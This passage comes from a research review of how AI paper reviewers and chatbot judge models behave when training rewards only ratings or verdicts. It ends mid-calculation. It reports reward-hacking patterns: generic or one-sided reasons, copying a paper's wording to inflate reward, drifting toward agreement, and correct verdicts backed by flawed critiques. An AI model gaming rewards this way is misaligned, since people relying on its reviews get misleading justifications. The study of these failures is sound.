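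An author can't rely on these gains, however. Scores rose substantially when Opus 4.8 applied all six positive changes at once, but there was almost no gain when GPT-5.5 was given the same instruction. The strict prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't make the reviewers consistently less sensitive to rhetoric. After rewriting, low initial scores from an AI reviewer tended to rise and high ones tended to fall. Some of that may be chance, since an unusually low first score is often followed by a more typical one.

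The rewriting models also had considerable freedom. A program checked that citations, equations, code and other fixed parts had survived, but the models could reorganise the text, alter tables and change how results were presented. They were instructed to preserve the science but may not always have done so. A cautious rewrite may also make a smaller claim, which a reviewer who trusts the paper has some reason to value less. The experiment is therefore a good measure of sensitivity to framing, but some of that sensitivity may be justified.

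These results contrast with the near-zero weight of confident words in the human decisions, although the two studies measure different things, since a rewrite changes much more than a few words. If human ratings do depend little on assertiveness, rewarding a model for matching them would not train it to favour assertiveness and might even reduce an existing preference. Tests of prompted models alone cannot show whether reinforcement learning on ratings increases or decreases sensitivity to rhetoric.

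### Adding figures

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) gave 165 ICLR 2026 manuscripts to two general models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B. Each model read the manuscripts both as text alone and as text with figures.

Giving the models a paper's figures along with its text raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Scores rose in every group of papers, including those that human reviewers had clearly rejected. The increase could be legitimate if the models had used the figures as evidence, but their odds of finding a planted error were about 1.5 times higher with the text alone.

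Alharbi also labelled the papers with prestigious or obscure universities, but this changed the average scores by less than 0.1 points. When the models saw only the text, their scores barely distinguished weak papers from strong ones. Both models gave clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances average scores between 7.0 and 7.2, while the human averages were 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8 respectively.

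### Breaking the research logic

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested the opposite case, in which the paper looks the same but its argument no longer holds. They treated a paper's reasoning as a chain in which a method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main findings. A language model extracted this chain from papers accepted at machine learning and language processing conferences, then broke one link at a time.

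There were three kinds of edit:

- A changed finding claims more than the conclusions support. In one paper, a model that had beaten certain competitors now "outperforms all existing models".
- A changed conclusion includes something the authors never measured, such as an extra improvement of 7% alongside a real one of 5%.
- A changed result contradicts what the authors conclude from it. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

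The model carried each change through the relevant passages so that the paper still read naturally. A reader can find all these faults by comparing parts of the paper, without knowing the literature. Human checkers judged that about 90% of the edits they examined damaged the paper's soundness, although they often disagreed with one another on individual cases.

A second set of edits left the science intact. These edits switched sentences between active and passive voice, switched between American and British spelling, added small language errors, or rearranged the layout. They show how much a review changes in response to unimportant edits. The final dataset, made from 133 papers, had 391 versions with broken logic and 540 with harmless edits.

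The AI reviewers included general models with two kinds of prompt, a multi-agent system called TreeReview, and two fine-tuned reviewers, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer. None was rewarded for matching human ratings. For each edited paper, Dycke and Gurevych compared the new review with the review of the original on the number of comments related to soundness, the share of positive statements, and the score.

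For every system and every measure, broken logic had no significantly greater effect than harmless edits. To compare systems, the researchers calculated

z = |average effect of broken logic − average effect of harmless edits| / standard deviation under harmless edits

and averaged it over the three measures. The values ranged from 0.018 to 0.126, with DeepReviewer at 0.042. A simulated reviewer that always mentioned the planted fault and lowered its score had a value of 1.70, so the method could detect a reviewer that reacted.

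There were also enough papers that an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would probably have been visible on any one measure. If we treat the edited versions as independent, the standard error of such a difference is roughly √(1/391 + 1/540), or 0.07 standard deviations. The true effects are therefore probably small compared with the variation that trivial edits cause.

Two versions of a paper with the same science often received quite different criticisms. The statements in DeepReviewer's reviews before and after harmless edits had an overlap of only 0.27, on a scale where 1 means that the two reviews make the same points. The most stable system had an overlap of 0.57. Some of this difference may be random variation in how a model writes, especially for the fine-tuned reviewers, which ran with their default settings.

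The result doesn't show that the reviewer missed every planted error. A single wrong number may not justify a lower score for an otherwise good paper, although the edits targeted each paper's most important finding. A review can also mention the planted error in place of another criticism, which would leave the number of soundness comments and the overall tone unchanged. Detecting this requires checking whether the review mentions the specific error.

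Alharbi tested two models on 55 manuscripts containing 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to check claims against results, tables and figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy degrades with depth when the tables show it improving. The gain from the added instruction suggests that the models can find some errors they don't look for by default.

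### Accurate scores and missed errors

*ProReviewer* reports the only comparison here that includes a reviewer with a rating reward. It tested that reviewer and several other systems on three versions of 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's papers, each version with a different fault. An LLM judge then checked whether any weakness listed in the review identified the fault. Of the judge's reported detections that people checked, 88% were correct.

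The table combines these results with the systems' score alignment on 1,000 ICLR 2026 papers. Score alignment is 1 − (average error / 9). The first four systems all use Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and were trained on the same ICLR 2025 data, so the leak in DeepReview's original dataset does not explain their differences. The other three, AI-Scientist-v2, TreeReview and AgentReview, prompt a much larger model without training it for reviewing.

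| System | Training | Score alignment | Average error | Planted errors mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | SFT | 0.84 | 1.4 | 2% |
| DeepReview | SFT | 0.85 | 1.4 | 5% |
| ReviewRL, reimplemented | SFT, then rewards for score and text | 0.89 | 1.0 | 17% |
| ProReviewer | SFT, then rewards for score and text | 0.88 | 1.1 | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Prompt only | 0.83 | 1.5 | 21% |
| TreeReview | Prompt only | 0.80 | 1.8 | 19% |
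| AgentReview | Prompt only | 0.78 | 2.0 | 15% |

Accurate scoring may have little to do with finding errors. The four trained systems have similar score alignment, but one mentions more than ten times as many planted errors as another. All three prompted systems score less accurately than CycleReviewer and DeepReview but mention several times as many errors.

But a constant guess can match the best alignment in the table if the ratings are spread about as widely as in earlier years. Paper Copilot gives a standard deviation of 1.26 for ICLR 2024, almost the same as for 2025. Its *ICLR Statistics* explains that these figures measure the spread of the papers' average ratings, the quantity needed here.

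The spread in the 2026 test set may have been different, since 33.1% of its papers were accepted, compared with 27% of all submissions according to the ICLR fact sheet. But a constant guess does well across a wide range of spreads. Always answering 5, close to the test set's average of 5.3, would score 0.91 with a standard deviation of 1.0, 0.89 with 1.25, 0.86 with 1.5, and 0.84 with 1.75. The constant guess would fall to CycleReviewer's level only if ratings were far more spread out than in the two previous years.

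The same calculation may explain why the prompted systems had lower alignment. The two general models Alharbi tested gave scores near 7 regardless of a paper's quality. With a standard deviation of 1.25, a program that always outputs 7 would have an alignment of 0.80, which is close to the prompted systems' results. Most of the difference between prompted and trained systems could therefore come from the trained systems learning that a typical paper gets a 5, not a 7, which a model can learn without getting better at telling papers apart.

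Similar alignment therefore does not show that the four trained systems are equally good at judging papers. A rank correlation for each system on the same papers would be a better test, but *ProReviewer* reports only alignment.

Rewards for the review text could also explain the entire gap in error detection between 5% and 17%. CycleReviewer and DeepReview were trained only by SFT, while the reimplemented ReviewRL and ProReviewer were also rewarded for technical depth and for tying criticisms to the paper. Those rewards favour specific comments, which are more likely to identify a planted error. No system in the table had a rating reward alone, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

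Even ReviewRL and ProReviewer, which share a base model and the same kinds of reward, differ in design. An error missing from ProReviewer's review may still appear in its log of evidence. The researchers inspected some of the faults in conclusions that its reviews left out, and found 44% of them in the log. If this share holds for all the omitted faults, ProReviewer identified about 59% of faults in conclusions and reported 27%.

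The test also measured only what the reviews mentioned, and did not compare each damaged paper's score with the original's. A reviewer could lower the score without mentioning the error, or describe the error and leave the score unchanged. Dycke and Gurevych did measure scores, but on systems without a rating reward. A study could fill this gap by running their comparison on a reviewer before and after reinforcement learning on ratings, and recording both the score and any mention of the error.

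*ProReviewer* provides better evidence that scores and text can improve separately. The team also ran its step-by-step method on the larger model without any training. The LLM judges rated the resulting reviews higher than the trained 8B version's on three of four measures of text quality and equal on the fourth. But score alignment was only 0.72, compared with 0.88 for the trained version, perhaps simply because the larger model's scores were too high.

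### Surface features as fair evidence

A defender of rating rewards can reply that many surface features are reasonable evidence of quality. Authors who run more experiments need more space to report them. An appendix may contain proofs a careful reader wants, and a mention of an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see whether it matters) usually means the authors ran one. Clear presentation has value in itself, and ICLR's review form includes a score for it. It may therefore be reasonable for a model with limited information to give longer papers slightly higher scores.

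This reply is strongest when someone uses the score as a rough forecast. If length predicts ratings among papers whose authors were not trying to influence an AI reviewer, using it improves the forecast. *PaperScorer* also suggests that such models learn more than length, because they did especially well on submissions to the AAAI conference, where accepted and rejected papers were equally long.

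The reply is weaker once authors know how the reviewer works. They can add pages or reframe their results far more easily than they can improve the experiments, and when they do, the cue no longer indicates quality. The cue also fails for unusual papers. Because most short papers are weaker, the reviewer gives too low a score to a short paper with a decisive experiment and too high a score to a long paper with a broken argument.

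It also doesn't help with the written review. Suppose a paper's length raises its score from 5 to 6. A review that gave length as the reason would be accurate but of little use to an area chair, who can already see how long the paper is. A review that credited thorough experiments would sound better, but if the model never checked the experiments, that reason would have played no part in the score.

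## What happens to the review text when only the rating is rewarded

A rating reward encourages better criticism only when that criticism makes the scores more accurate. An ablation of ReviewRL comes closest to testing how much this improves the review text.

ReviewRL gives equal weight to its rule-based reward and its LLM judge's reward. The judge's reward is 1 if the judge ranks the model's review above a reference review, and 0 if it ranks the reference higher. Zeng and colleagues also trained a version with only the rule-based reward, which is for an accurate rating and a complete review.

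### ReviewRL without its text reward

Zeng and colleagues write that rewarding only agreement with human ratings led to "overly generic reviews" with little depth or useful advice. The problem is milder in their measurements, for which another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scored the reviews from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

| Quality | SFT only | Reinforcement learning without the judge | Full system |
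|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the paper's main topics | 4.07 | 4.05 | 4.36 |
| Similarity to a plausible human critique | 4.01 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Correctness of claims | 4.18 | 4.17 | 4.52 |
| Absence of invented content | 4.15 | 4.18 | 4.62 |
| Analytical depth | 3.99 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| Actionable insights | 3.97 | 3.90 | 4.12 |
| Adherence to review guidelines | 4.08 | 4.06 | 4.37 |

Without the judge, reinforcement learning barely changed the quality of the review text after SFT. Scores on the seven qualities fell by an average of 0.02, compared with a gain of 0.27 for the full system. The text did not collapse, and the evaluating model was capable of giving low marks. It gave CycleReviewer 3.00 for analytical depth and 2.86 for actionable insights.

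The largest drop, 0.07 for actionable insights, may be noise. The table has no margins of error, but if marks for individual reviews had a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two systems' averages over the 472 test papers would have a standard error of about 0.03. The drop is about twice that, and with seven qualities compared, one drop of that size could be due to chance.

Two explanations could reconcile this with the remark about generic reviews. The reviews may already have been generic after SFT, and the rating reward didn't fix them. Or the marks may be a poor measure of how generic a review is. A request for experiments on more datasets is rarely wrong, contains nothing made up and follows the usual guidelines, so it can do well on several of the seven qualities even though it would fit thousands of papers. A better measure would be to give readers a set of papers and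 a shuffled set of their reviews, and see how often they can match each review to its paper.

The seven marks also tend to rise and fall together across systems. Zeng and colleagues conclude that good reviewing requires many skills at once. The pattern could equally mean that the evaluating model bases all seven marks on one overall judgment, in which case the table contains less evidence than it appears to.

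### What the ablation leaves open

The full system's 15 optimisation steps used a batch size of 128. If the batch size counts papers, training used about 1,900 of the roughly 18,000 training papers. If it counts rollouts, at eight per paper, training used 240.

The judge's reward changed the text within fifteen steps. Assuming the version without the judge trained for as long, too little training can't fully explain why its text didn't change. But a rating reward affects the text only indirectly and might need a longer run to change it. We can't tell from the ablation whether the reviews would improve over hundreds of steps or slowly get worse as the penalty for drifting from the SFT model became less effective.

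A more serious gap is that Zeng and colleagues report no rating accuracy for the version without the judge, so the published results fit two explanations. If its ratings became much more accurate while its reviews stayed the same, that would be good evidence that a model can learn to score papers without learning to criticise them. If its ratings barely improved, the unchanged reviews would only show that the model had learned very little.

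They also don't test whether the text and the rating agree. Two sets of reviews can earn the same marks for depth and correctness even if the text matches the ratings in only one of them.

Because the evaluator is a language model, the full system's gain of 0.27 may overstate how much better its reviews would seem to an area chair. The judge used in training compared reviews on factual accuracy, completeness, detail, comparison with related work, constructiveness and clarity, which overlap heavily with the seven qualities in the table. That judge (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) was a different model from the evaluator, but the full system may have learned to write text that language models in general rate highly. Its reviews also grew longer until about the tenth step, and extra length can bias a judge. The comparison between SFT and the version without the judge is less prone to this problem, because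 neither was trained on a judge's verdicts.

### The full system's rating gains

ReviewRL's ratings improved with the full reward, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. The rank correlation with human ratings nearly doubled, from 0.34 to 0.63, while the mean squared error fell by only 9%. The same recipe lowered the squared error of a different base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 3.01 to 2.80. The share of paper pairs that the model put in the same order as the human reviewers rose from 52.8% to 57.9%, where a tie counted as a failure if the human ratings differed. DeepReviewer-7B, which had no reinforcement learning, did better on that last measure, at 63.9%.

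These gains can't be credited to the rating reward alone, because the judge supplied half of the total reward. A rollout with an exact rating and a review that loses to the reference earns 0.5. If we assume σ = 1 and a weight of 1 on the rating, a rollout whose rating is three points off but whose review wins earns about 0.51, so training treats the two as nearly equal.

The judge could also have improved the ratings indirectly. A review that discusses the paper's actual faults gives the model a better basis for choosing a rating. The reference reviews come from summaries of human reviews or from the meta-reviews in DeepReview's data. Competing against them may have taught the model to raise the points that matter to human reviewers, which would help it predict their scores.

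The rating reward may still account for most of the effect. Comparing the full system's ratings with those of the version without the judge would largely settle this.

### Lower rating error with poorer reviews

If accurate ratings and good criticism normally go together, rewarding accurate ratings might also improve the criticism somewhat. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for and against this link. It compared 15 systems (nine general models, two prompted reviewing systems and four fine-tuned reviewers) on 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. None was trained with a rating reward, so the study can only show how ratings and text relate across models trained in other ways.

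The team used a language model to break each review into individual points and match the AI reviewer's points with those of the human reviewers. Weakness recall is the share of one human reviewer's criticisms that also appear in the AI review. Since reviewers of the same paper often raise different issues, the measure uses whichever human reviewer the AI review matches best.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a lower average rating error than the much more capable GPT-5.2 (1.03 versus 1.14), but also a lower weakness recall (0.25 versus 0.42). Li and colleagues conclude that a low rating error does not guarantee a useful review, and say the small model's reviews lack the richness and depth of GPT-5.2's.

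GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B are closer on review text than their recall figures suggest. Only 19% of GPT-5.2's criticisms matched any human criticism, compared with 28% of Qwen3-8B's. A model that lists more criticisms will usually recover more of the human ones but also produce more that match nothing. The F1 score, which balances recall against the share of criticisms that matched, was 0.25 for GPT-5.2 and 0.24 for Qwen3-8B. Much of GPT-5.2's advantage in recall may therefore come from writing more. The similar F1 scores don't show that the reviews are equally good, because an unmatched criticism may still be correct.

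The rating errors are even weaker evidence of judgement, since a constant guess does well here too. In the test set, 70% of the individual human ratings were a 5 or a 6, and always answering 6 would give an average error of roughly 0.97 or less. All nine general models had higher errors. Qwen3-8B may have a lower error than GPT-5.2 only because its scores are closer to the middle.

By contrast, Li and colleagues found that among the nine general models, those with higher weakness recall tended to have lower rating error (a correlation of −0.781). They argue that a model needs to notice the same weaknesses as human experts before its scores can be reliable.

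Two Llama models produce most of this correlation. Both had a recall of only 0.16 and errors above 2.3. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.27 for the other seven models, which is too weak to mean much with so few points. Over all 15 systems it is about −0.26. The exceptions are large:

| System | Weakness recall | Average rating error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.42 | 1.14 |
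| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 2.51 |
| OpenReviewer-8B, fine-tuned for reviewing | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| AI-Scientist, prompting GPT-5 | 0.38 | 2.68 |

OpenReviewer raised few of the criticisms that human reviewers made but had one of the lowest rating errors. AI-Scientist raised twice as many of them and had the highest error. Raising the same criticisms as human reviewers is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a low rating error, at least on a test set with so many middling papers.

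Both of the team's findings can still be true, because a correlation across models is only a tendency and two models can easily go against it. The correlation may come from overall ability, since a very weak model will probably misread papers, miss their faults and rate them badly, while a stronger one does better at all three. The correlation therefore doesn't imply that improving one model's ratings will improve its criticism.

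Comparing a model with and without fine-tuning is more relevant, because the underlying model stays the same. Li and colleagues compared OpenReviewer with Llama-3.1-8B, which had no reviewer training. Rating error fell by about two-thirds, from 2.51 to 0.86, while weakness recall rose only from 0.16 to 0.19. Between Llama-3.1-70B and CycleReviewer-70B, the error fell from 2.32 to 1.29 and recall rose from 0.16 to 0.20. The ratings improved far more than the criticism did, probably because the models learned where human scores usually fall. Li and colleagues take the higher recall as a sign that training taught the models what human experts care about. But these models also trained on the text of human reviews, which a rating reward doesn't use, so a rating reward would presumably improve recall even less.

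ReviewRL's ablation points the same way, since its reviews came no closer to a plausible human critique without the judge.

### No second rating-only ablation

No AI reviewer published in 2026 appears to have repeated ReviewRL's ablation with measurements of the text. Several came close.

*ProReviewer*'s main training ablation compares the finished system only with SFT and with no training. A close to ideal comparison for this question would be a copy of the model saved after the first phase of reinforcement learning, before the team added a reward for the text. The SFT version is also an awkward baseline because it produced a valid review only 29.2% of the time, compared with 98.7% after reinforcement learning. Among valid reviews, the average score, which covers four text qualities and score alignment, rose by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that gain comes from both phases together.

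Rasool and colleagues tried several versions of ReviewGuard's citation-based reward, which does not depend on the review text. On their validation papers, the rank correlation between ratings and citations was 0.279 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.318 with a simple reward for telling high-citation papers from low-citation ones, and 0.461 with the final reward. These comparisons don't measure the quality of the reviews. Training also capped each output at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which left little room for the text to develop.

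Other teams left the rating out of the reward. *ActReview* compares its tailored rubrics with a fixed rubric and with a judge's direct score, and all three reward the review's text. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* deliberately removed ratings from its data because the available scores usually date from after the authors' replies, when reviewers may have changed their minds, while the written criticism dates from before. If a paper received a harsh first review, its authors answered every point and it ended up with an 8, a model trained on that pair would learn to give an 8 with a harsh review.

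This problem affects any rating reward that uses final scores, even when human reviewers are perfectly consistent. ProReviewer avoids it by pairing each paper's original version with the initial reviews and scores.

### Rewarding the text and ignoring the rating

Some AI reviewers are instead rewarded for the review text and not for the rating. Their results show that reinforcement learning can change the text a great deal when the reward measures the text, though not always for the better.

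*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) rewards eight kinds of content, including criticism, examples, praise and suggestions. A classifier labels each sentence, and the reward depends on the share of sentences of each kind. A ninth component, METEOR, measures how much wording the review shares with the paper. None of the nine components measures whether a criticism is correct.

The team trained two versions. REMOR-U weighted all nine reward components equally, and its total reward reached 3.88 out of 9, compared with 1.32 for the original model before any training on reviews. REMOR-H used weights derived from a small set of human preferences between reviews. Those weights put 8.67 of the 9 available points on wording shared with the paper and only 0.01 on criticism. A review can share more words with a paper by repeating more of it. REMOR-H's reviews earned the highest reward under those weights,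 but Taechoyotin and Acuna found them too long, redundant and hard to understand.

Training changed the text of REMOR's reviews substantially, unlike that of the ReviewRL version without the judge. REMOR trained for 864 steps, although each step used far fewer papers than ReviewRL's. It is less clear whether the reviews became more useful, because the main evaluation used the same reward function as the training and no human experts compared the reviews.

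A later system, *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026), keeps the nine components and adds two rewards for agreeing with background material written by language models. One covers descriptions of the paper's figures, and the other covers an assessment of its novelty. When a review discusses novelty, for example, the reward is the share of its sentences about novelty that are consistent with the assessment.

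REM-CTX had the highest total quality score of the seven systems compared, again according to the classifiers that supplied its reward. But criticism was the only component that fell during training, and it tended to fall as praise and agreement with the novelty assessment rose. A reviewer that disputes a favourable assessment loses reward even when it is right, so training may have pushed the model towards agreeing.

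*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what happens when a text reward leaves something out. The researchers trained a model to write a list of criticisms with no score, using a reward that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of criticisms that rest on correct premises and raise a serious concern about a main claim. Recall is the share of known good criticisms that the list covers.

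Reviews got worse on whichever quality the reward no longer measured. When the team removed the check for correct premises, precision fell from 47.4% to 13.1%, while recall rose slightly from 51.4% to 53.0%. When it removed the reward for recall, precision rose to 65.0% but recall fell to 10.3%.

That is much worse than ReviewRL's result, where the text stayed about the same without its reward. The difference is probably that Ryu and colleagues still rewarded the model for serious-sounding criticisms that covered the known ones, and a model can produce more of those if it doesn't have to check its facts. ReviewRL's remaining reward put no such direct pressure on the text. A rating reward may therefore be less likely than a badly chosen text reward to ruin a review quickly, but it also gives the model little incentive to improve the review.

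## Controlled experiments on judge models: similar verdicts, worse reasons

ReviewRL's ablation was too short to show how a longer run would affect the text. Better-controlled evidence comes from generative reward models, which judge chatbot answers. A generative reward model is a language model that reads a user's request and two answers, writes its reasons, and picks the better answer. Developers use its choices as rewards when they train chatbots.

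Such a judge is usually trained with a reward for making the same choice as the human. This outcome-only training closely resembles a rating reward, because the model gives its reasons before its verdict and a program checks only the verdict. In early 2026, researchers trained judges in matched pairs that shared a starting model, data and settings and differed only in the reward. These judges did not read scientific papers, but no comparison of AI reviewers has yet been as well controlled.

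### Measuring agreement with human reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of the human experts' reasons a judge finds. The reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, kept concrete faults that a reader could confirm in the answers, dropped vague remarks, and merged duplicates. The researchers checked 93 of the lists by hand and found them faithful to the experts' explanations. The benchmark has 1,000 comparisons, with an average of 4.4 human points each.

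The judge under test lists its five most important reasons, and another language model matches them to the human points. A match scores 1 if the judge identified the same problem with the same evidence. It scores 0 if the judge missed the problem or mentioned it too vaguely to locate, and partial matches fall in between. Each reason can count towards only one human point, so a sweeping remark such as "Response A has many errors" can't cover three of them. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points recovered:

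rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / Hₖ)

N is the number of comparisons, Sₖ is the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows for comparison k, and Hₖ is the number of human points in that comparison. The formula doesn't directly penalize false or irrelevant reasons, though each one takes up a place on the list.

One comparison shows what the measure picks up. A user wanted short advertisements with the message "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a limit of 100. The experts preferred answer B and made four points:

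- Answer A never mentions the product name, "Tips".
- It uses hashtags, which don't suit the format.
- Its advertisements run over 100 characters.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The rationale from o3 identified the missing name, the broken limit and B's own omission, and scored 3/4. The rationale from o3-mini scored 0/4. It praised B's emojis and clear labels, and credited B for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", but did not address whether A kept to the limit. Across the benchmark, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

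The measure seems fairly stable. When Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the model that does the matching, the scores hardly changed (R² = 0.983). The ranking of judges was also similar on a second benchmark of creative writing, with different annotators (rank correlation of 0.85). Even the best of the 19 models they tested recovered only about 40% of the human points.

### How the reasons changed under outcome-only training

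The team then trained two versions of a judge on HelpSteer3, one with a reward for the correct choice alone and the other with a reward that also required good reasons. During training, both versions chose correctly about equally often. The outcome-only version's reasons got steadily worse, and by the end they scored about 24% lower on the reward that only the other version received.

Outcome-only training also reduced the judge's rationale consistency from its starting level. It fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108 (16%) on the HelpSteer3 benchmark and from 0.2385 to 0.1677 (30%) on creative writing, which was not part of the training data. On a typical HelpSteer3 comparison, the judge found about 0.9 of the 4.4 human points, down from about 1.1.

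The published table has no margins of error. If scores on single comparisons had a standard deviation of 0.25, the two drops would be about three times their standard errors or a little more, so the choice of test items probably doesn't explain them. A second training run could still give different results.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also sorted the reasons by type. Some cited evidence, such as the exact place where an answer went wrong. Some named a professional-sounding criterion without locating the problem ("the code has a logical error"), and others were generic or about style ("Response B is more detailed"). Most reasons cited evidence before training, but outcome-only training shifted them towards the vaguer types.

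A more detailed check used seven kinds of flaw, which another model, DeepSeek-R1, marked in each reason:

- remarks about style only
- claims that an answer is more correct, without evidence
- claims that it is more relevant, without pointing to any content
- praise for one answer with no comparison to the other
- claims that no reader could verify or refute
- conclusions that do not follow
- contradictions within the list

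One-sided praise rose the most, from 17.76% of reasons to 61.97%. Remarks about style and unverifiable claims also became more common.

The fall in rationale consistency partly reflects the rise in praise. GPT-5 was told to keep only problems and errors when splitting up the human explanations, so praise for the better answer can match a human point only if it also exposes a fault. In one published example, the human experts objected that an answer about a video game character lacked a section on unique abilities. The judge made the same objection before training. After outcome-only training, it praised the other answer for including all the required sections and scored zero, even though this is nearly the same observation.

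This makes the measure harsh on chatbot judges, but that suits paper review, because authors and area chairs need to know what a paper is missing. A review that replaces "there is no comparison with the standard method" with general praise loses its most useful sentence, even if the praise is accurate.

Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that a judge stops citing evidence because careful checking is only weakly connected to the reward. The model drops this laborious work and relies on easier cues that earn about as much. But the reward doesn't penalize effort, so something else must discourage checking. One possibility is that specific claims are risky. A judge that miscounts the characters in an advertisement may choose the wrong answer as a result, while favoring the "more detailed" answer rarely leads to the wrong choice if the better answer usually is more detailed.

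They also suggest that the judge often picks the winner first and praises it afterwards. The flaw rates are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a judge could also end up with one-sided praise by looking for merits in each answer and choosing the one with more.

Worse reasons may eventually make the verdicts worse too. On two harder benchmarks, the smaller judge averaged 76.8% when rewarded only for its verdicts and 82.9% when also rewarded for its reasons. The two versions' verdicts were equally good only on the kind of comparison both had trained on.

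### Mixed results from another group

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, ran a similar experiment with different data and a different training algorithm. They measured the share of correct choices with unsound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each comparison and then checked whether the judge's text named the same decisive factor. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3 before and after outcome-only training.

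| Model | Dataset | Correct choices, before → after | Unsound reasons among correct choices, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9% → 72.9% | 45.8% → 44.6% |
| 8B | RewardBench2 | 82.7% → 89.2% | 24.6% → 25.9% |
| 8B | PPE-Preference | 62.2% → 63.7% | 45.2% → 47.4% |
| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 74.1% → 75.5% | 40.0% → 46.9% |
| 14B | RewardBench2 | 87.9% → 88.1% | 20.1% → 29.0% |
| 14B | PPE-Preference | 65.2% → 65.7% | 36.9% → 45.7% |

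The larger model showed the same pattern as the other team's experiment. Its choices barely improved, while unsound reasons became 7 to 9 percentage points more common on all three datasets. The smaller model's reasons hardly changed. On RewardBench2, it gave a correct choice with sound reasons in 66.1% of comparisons, up from 62.4%, because it chose correctly more often.

Lai and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the outcome encourages superficial shortcuts. Their results for the 14B model support this, but their results for the 8B model suggest that it doesn't always happen. The 8B model started with worse reasons on every dataset, so its reasons may have had less room to get worse.

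They also found that chatbots tended to turn out worse when trained with judges that less often chose correctly for sound reasons. Qwen3-14B, before any of this training, and another judge called RRM-32B chose correctly about equally often on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), but the reasons were unsound for 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices and 59.0% of RRM-32B's. The team used each judge to train a chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the chatbot trained with RRM-32B got much worse while the other improved. The two judges differ in more than their reasons, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the reasons made the difference. Across the handful of judges the team tried, though, the resulting chatbot's average score on other tests correlated much more strongly with the share of HelpSteer3 choices the judge got right for sound reasons (0.947) than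 with the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 (0.366).

Authors could put the same kind of pressure on an AI reviewer by revising their papers until its score went up. A score based on shortcuts might predict human ratings well for ordinary papers but fail for papers revised this way.

### Right choices with flawed critiques

Judges' critiques can be checked without a before-and-after comparison, and they are often flawed even when the judge chooses correctly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3. When RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge, chose correctly, its critique was flawed 44.24% of the time. The figures were 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

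These percentages cover only the comparisons that the judge got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in about 82% of cases on this dataset, so it made a correct choice but wrote a flawed critique in about 21% of all its comparisons. For the 7B judge, which was right 65% of the time, the figure was about 29%.

Wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques. If we treat "almost always" as "always", we can also estimate how often each judge chose correctly when its critique was flawed:

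| Judge | Correct choices | Flawed critiques among correct choices | Estimated correct choices when the critique was flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 (7B) | 65% | 44% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 34% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26% | 54% |

The estimates are close to 50%, so a judge with a flawed critique did about as well as chance. In these models, the critique therefore carries information about the verdict. An outcome reward should somewhat favour sound critiques, since they lead to correct choices more often, but it also rewards about half of the flawed ones.

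The exact rates depend heavily on the measure. Lai and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3 and put its share of unsound reasons at 12.4%, less than half the figure from Wang, Wang and colleagues. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the critiques with human ones, while Lai and colleagues compared them with explanations that Gemini 3 Pro had put together from human judgements. A judge from the same family of models may match those explanations more easily. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate on the dataset, at 5.6%, but it also wrote the references and did the checking.

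Some of the "flawed" critiques may be sound but different from the references, since two readers can prefer the same answer for different good reasons. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem in practice because strong models have low rates of flawed critiques. However, those models may agree with the references partly because they explain things in similar ways. Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the checker, agreed with human labels on about 92% of critiques in a test of only 49. Errors at that rate could shift the results by several points but are unlikely to account for all of the flawed critiques.

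### Why mathematics is different

Outcome rewards work well in mathematics, and Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether models there also give correct answers with bad reasoning. All the models they examined did this extremely rarely on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

They attribute this to the number of possible answers. A judge that compares two responses can be right half the time without understanding either, but a model with faulty reasoning will rarely reach the right answer to a mathematics problem, which may be any number or expression.

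A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share q of the tasks and always gets those right. On the rest it guesses, with a probability g of being right. The share of its correct answers that come from guessing is

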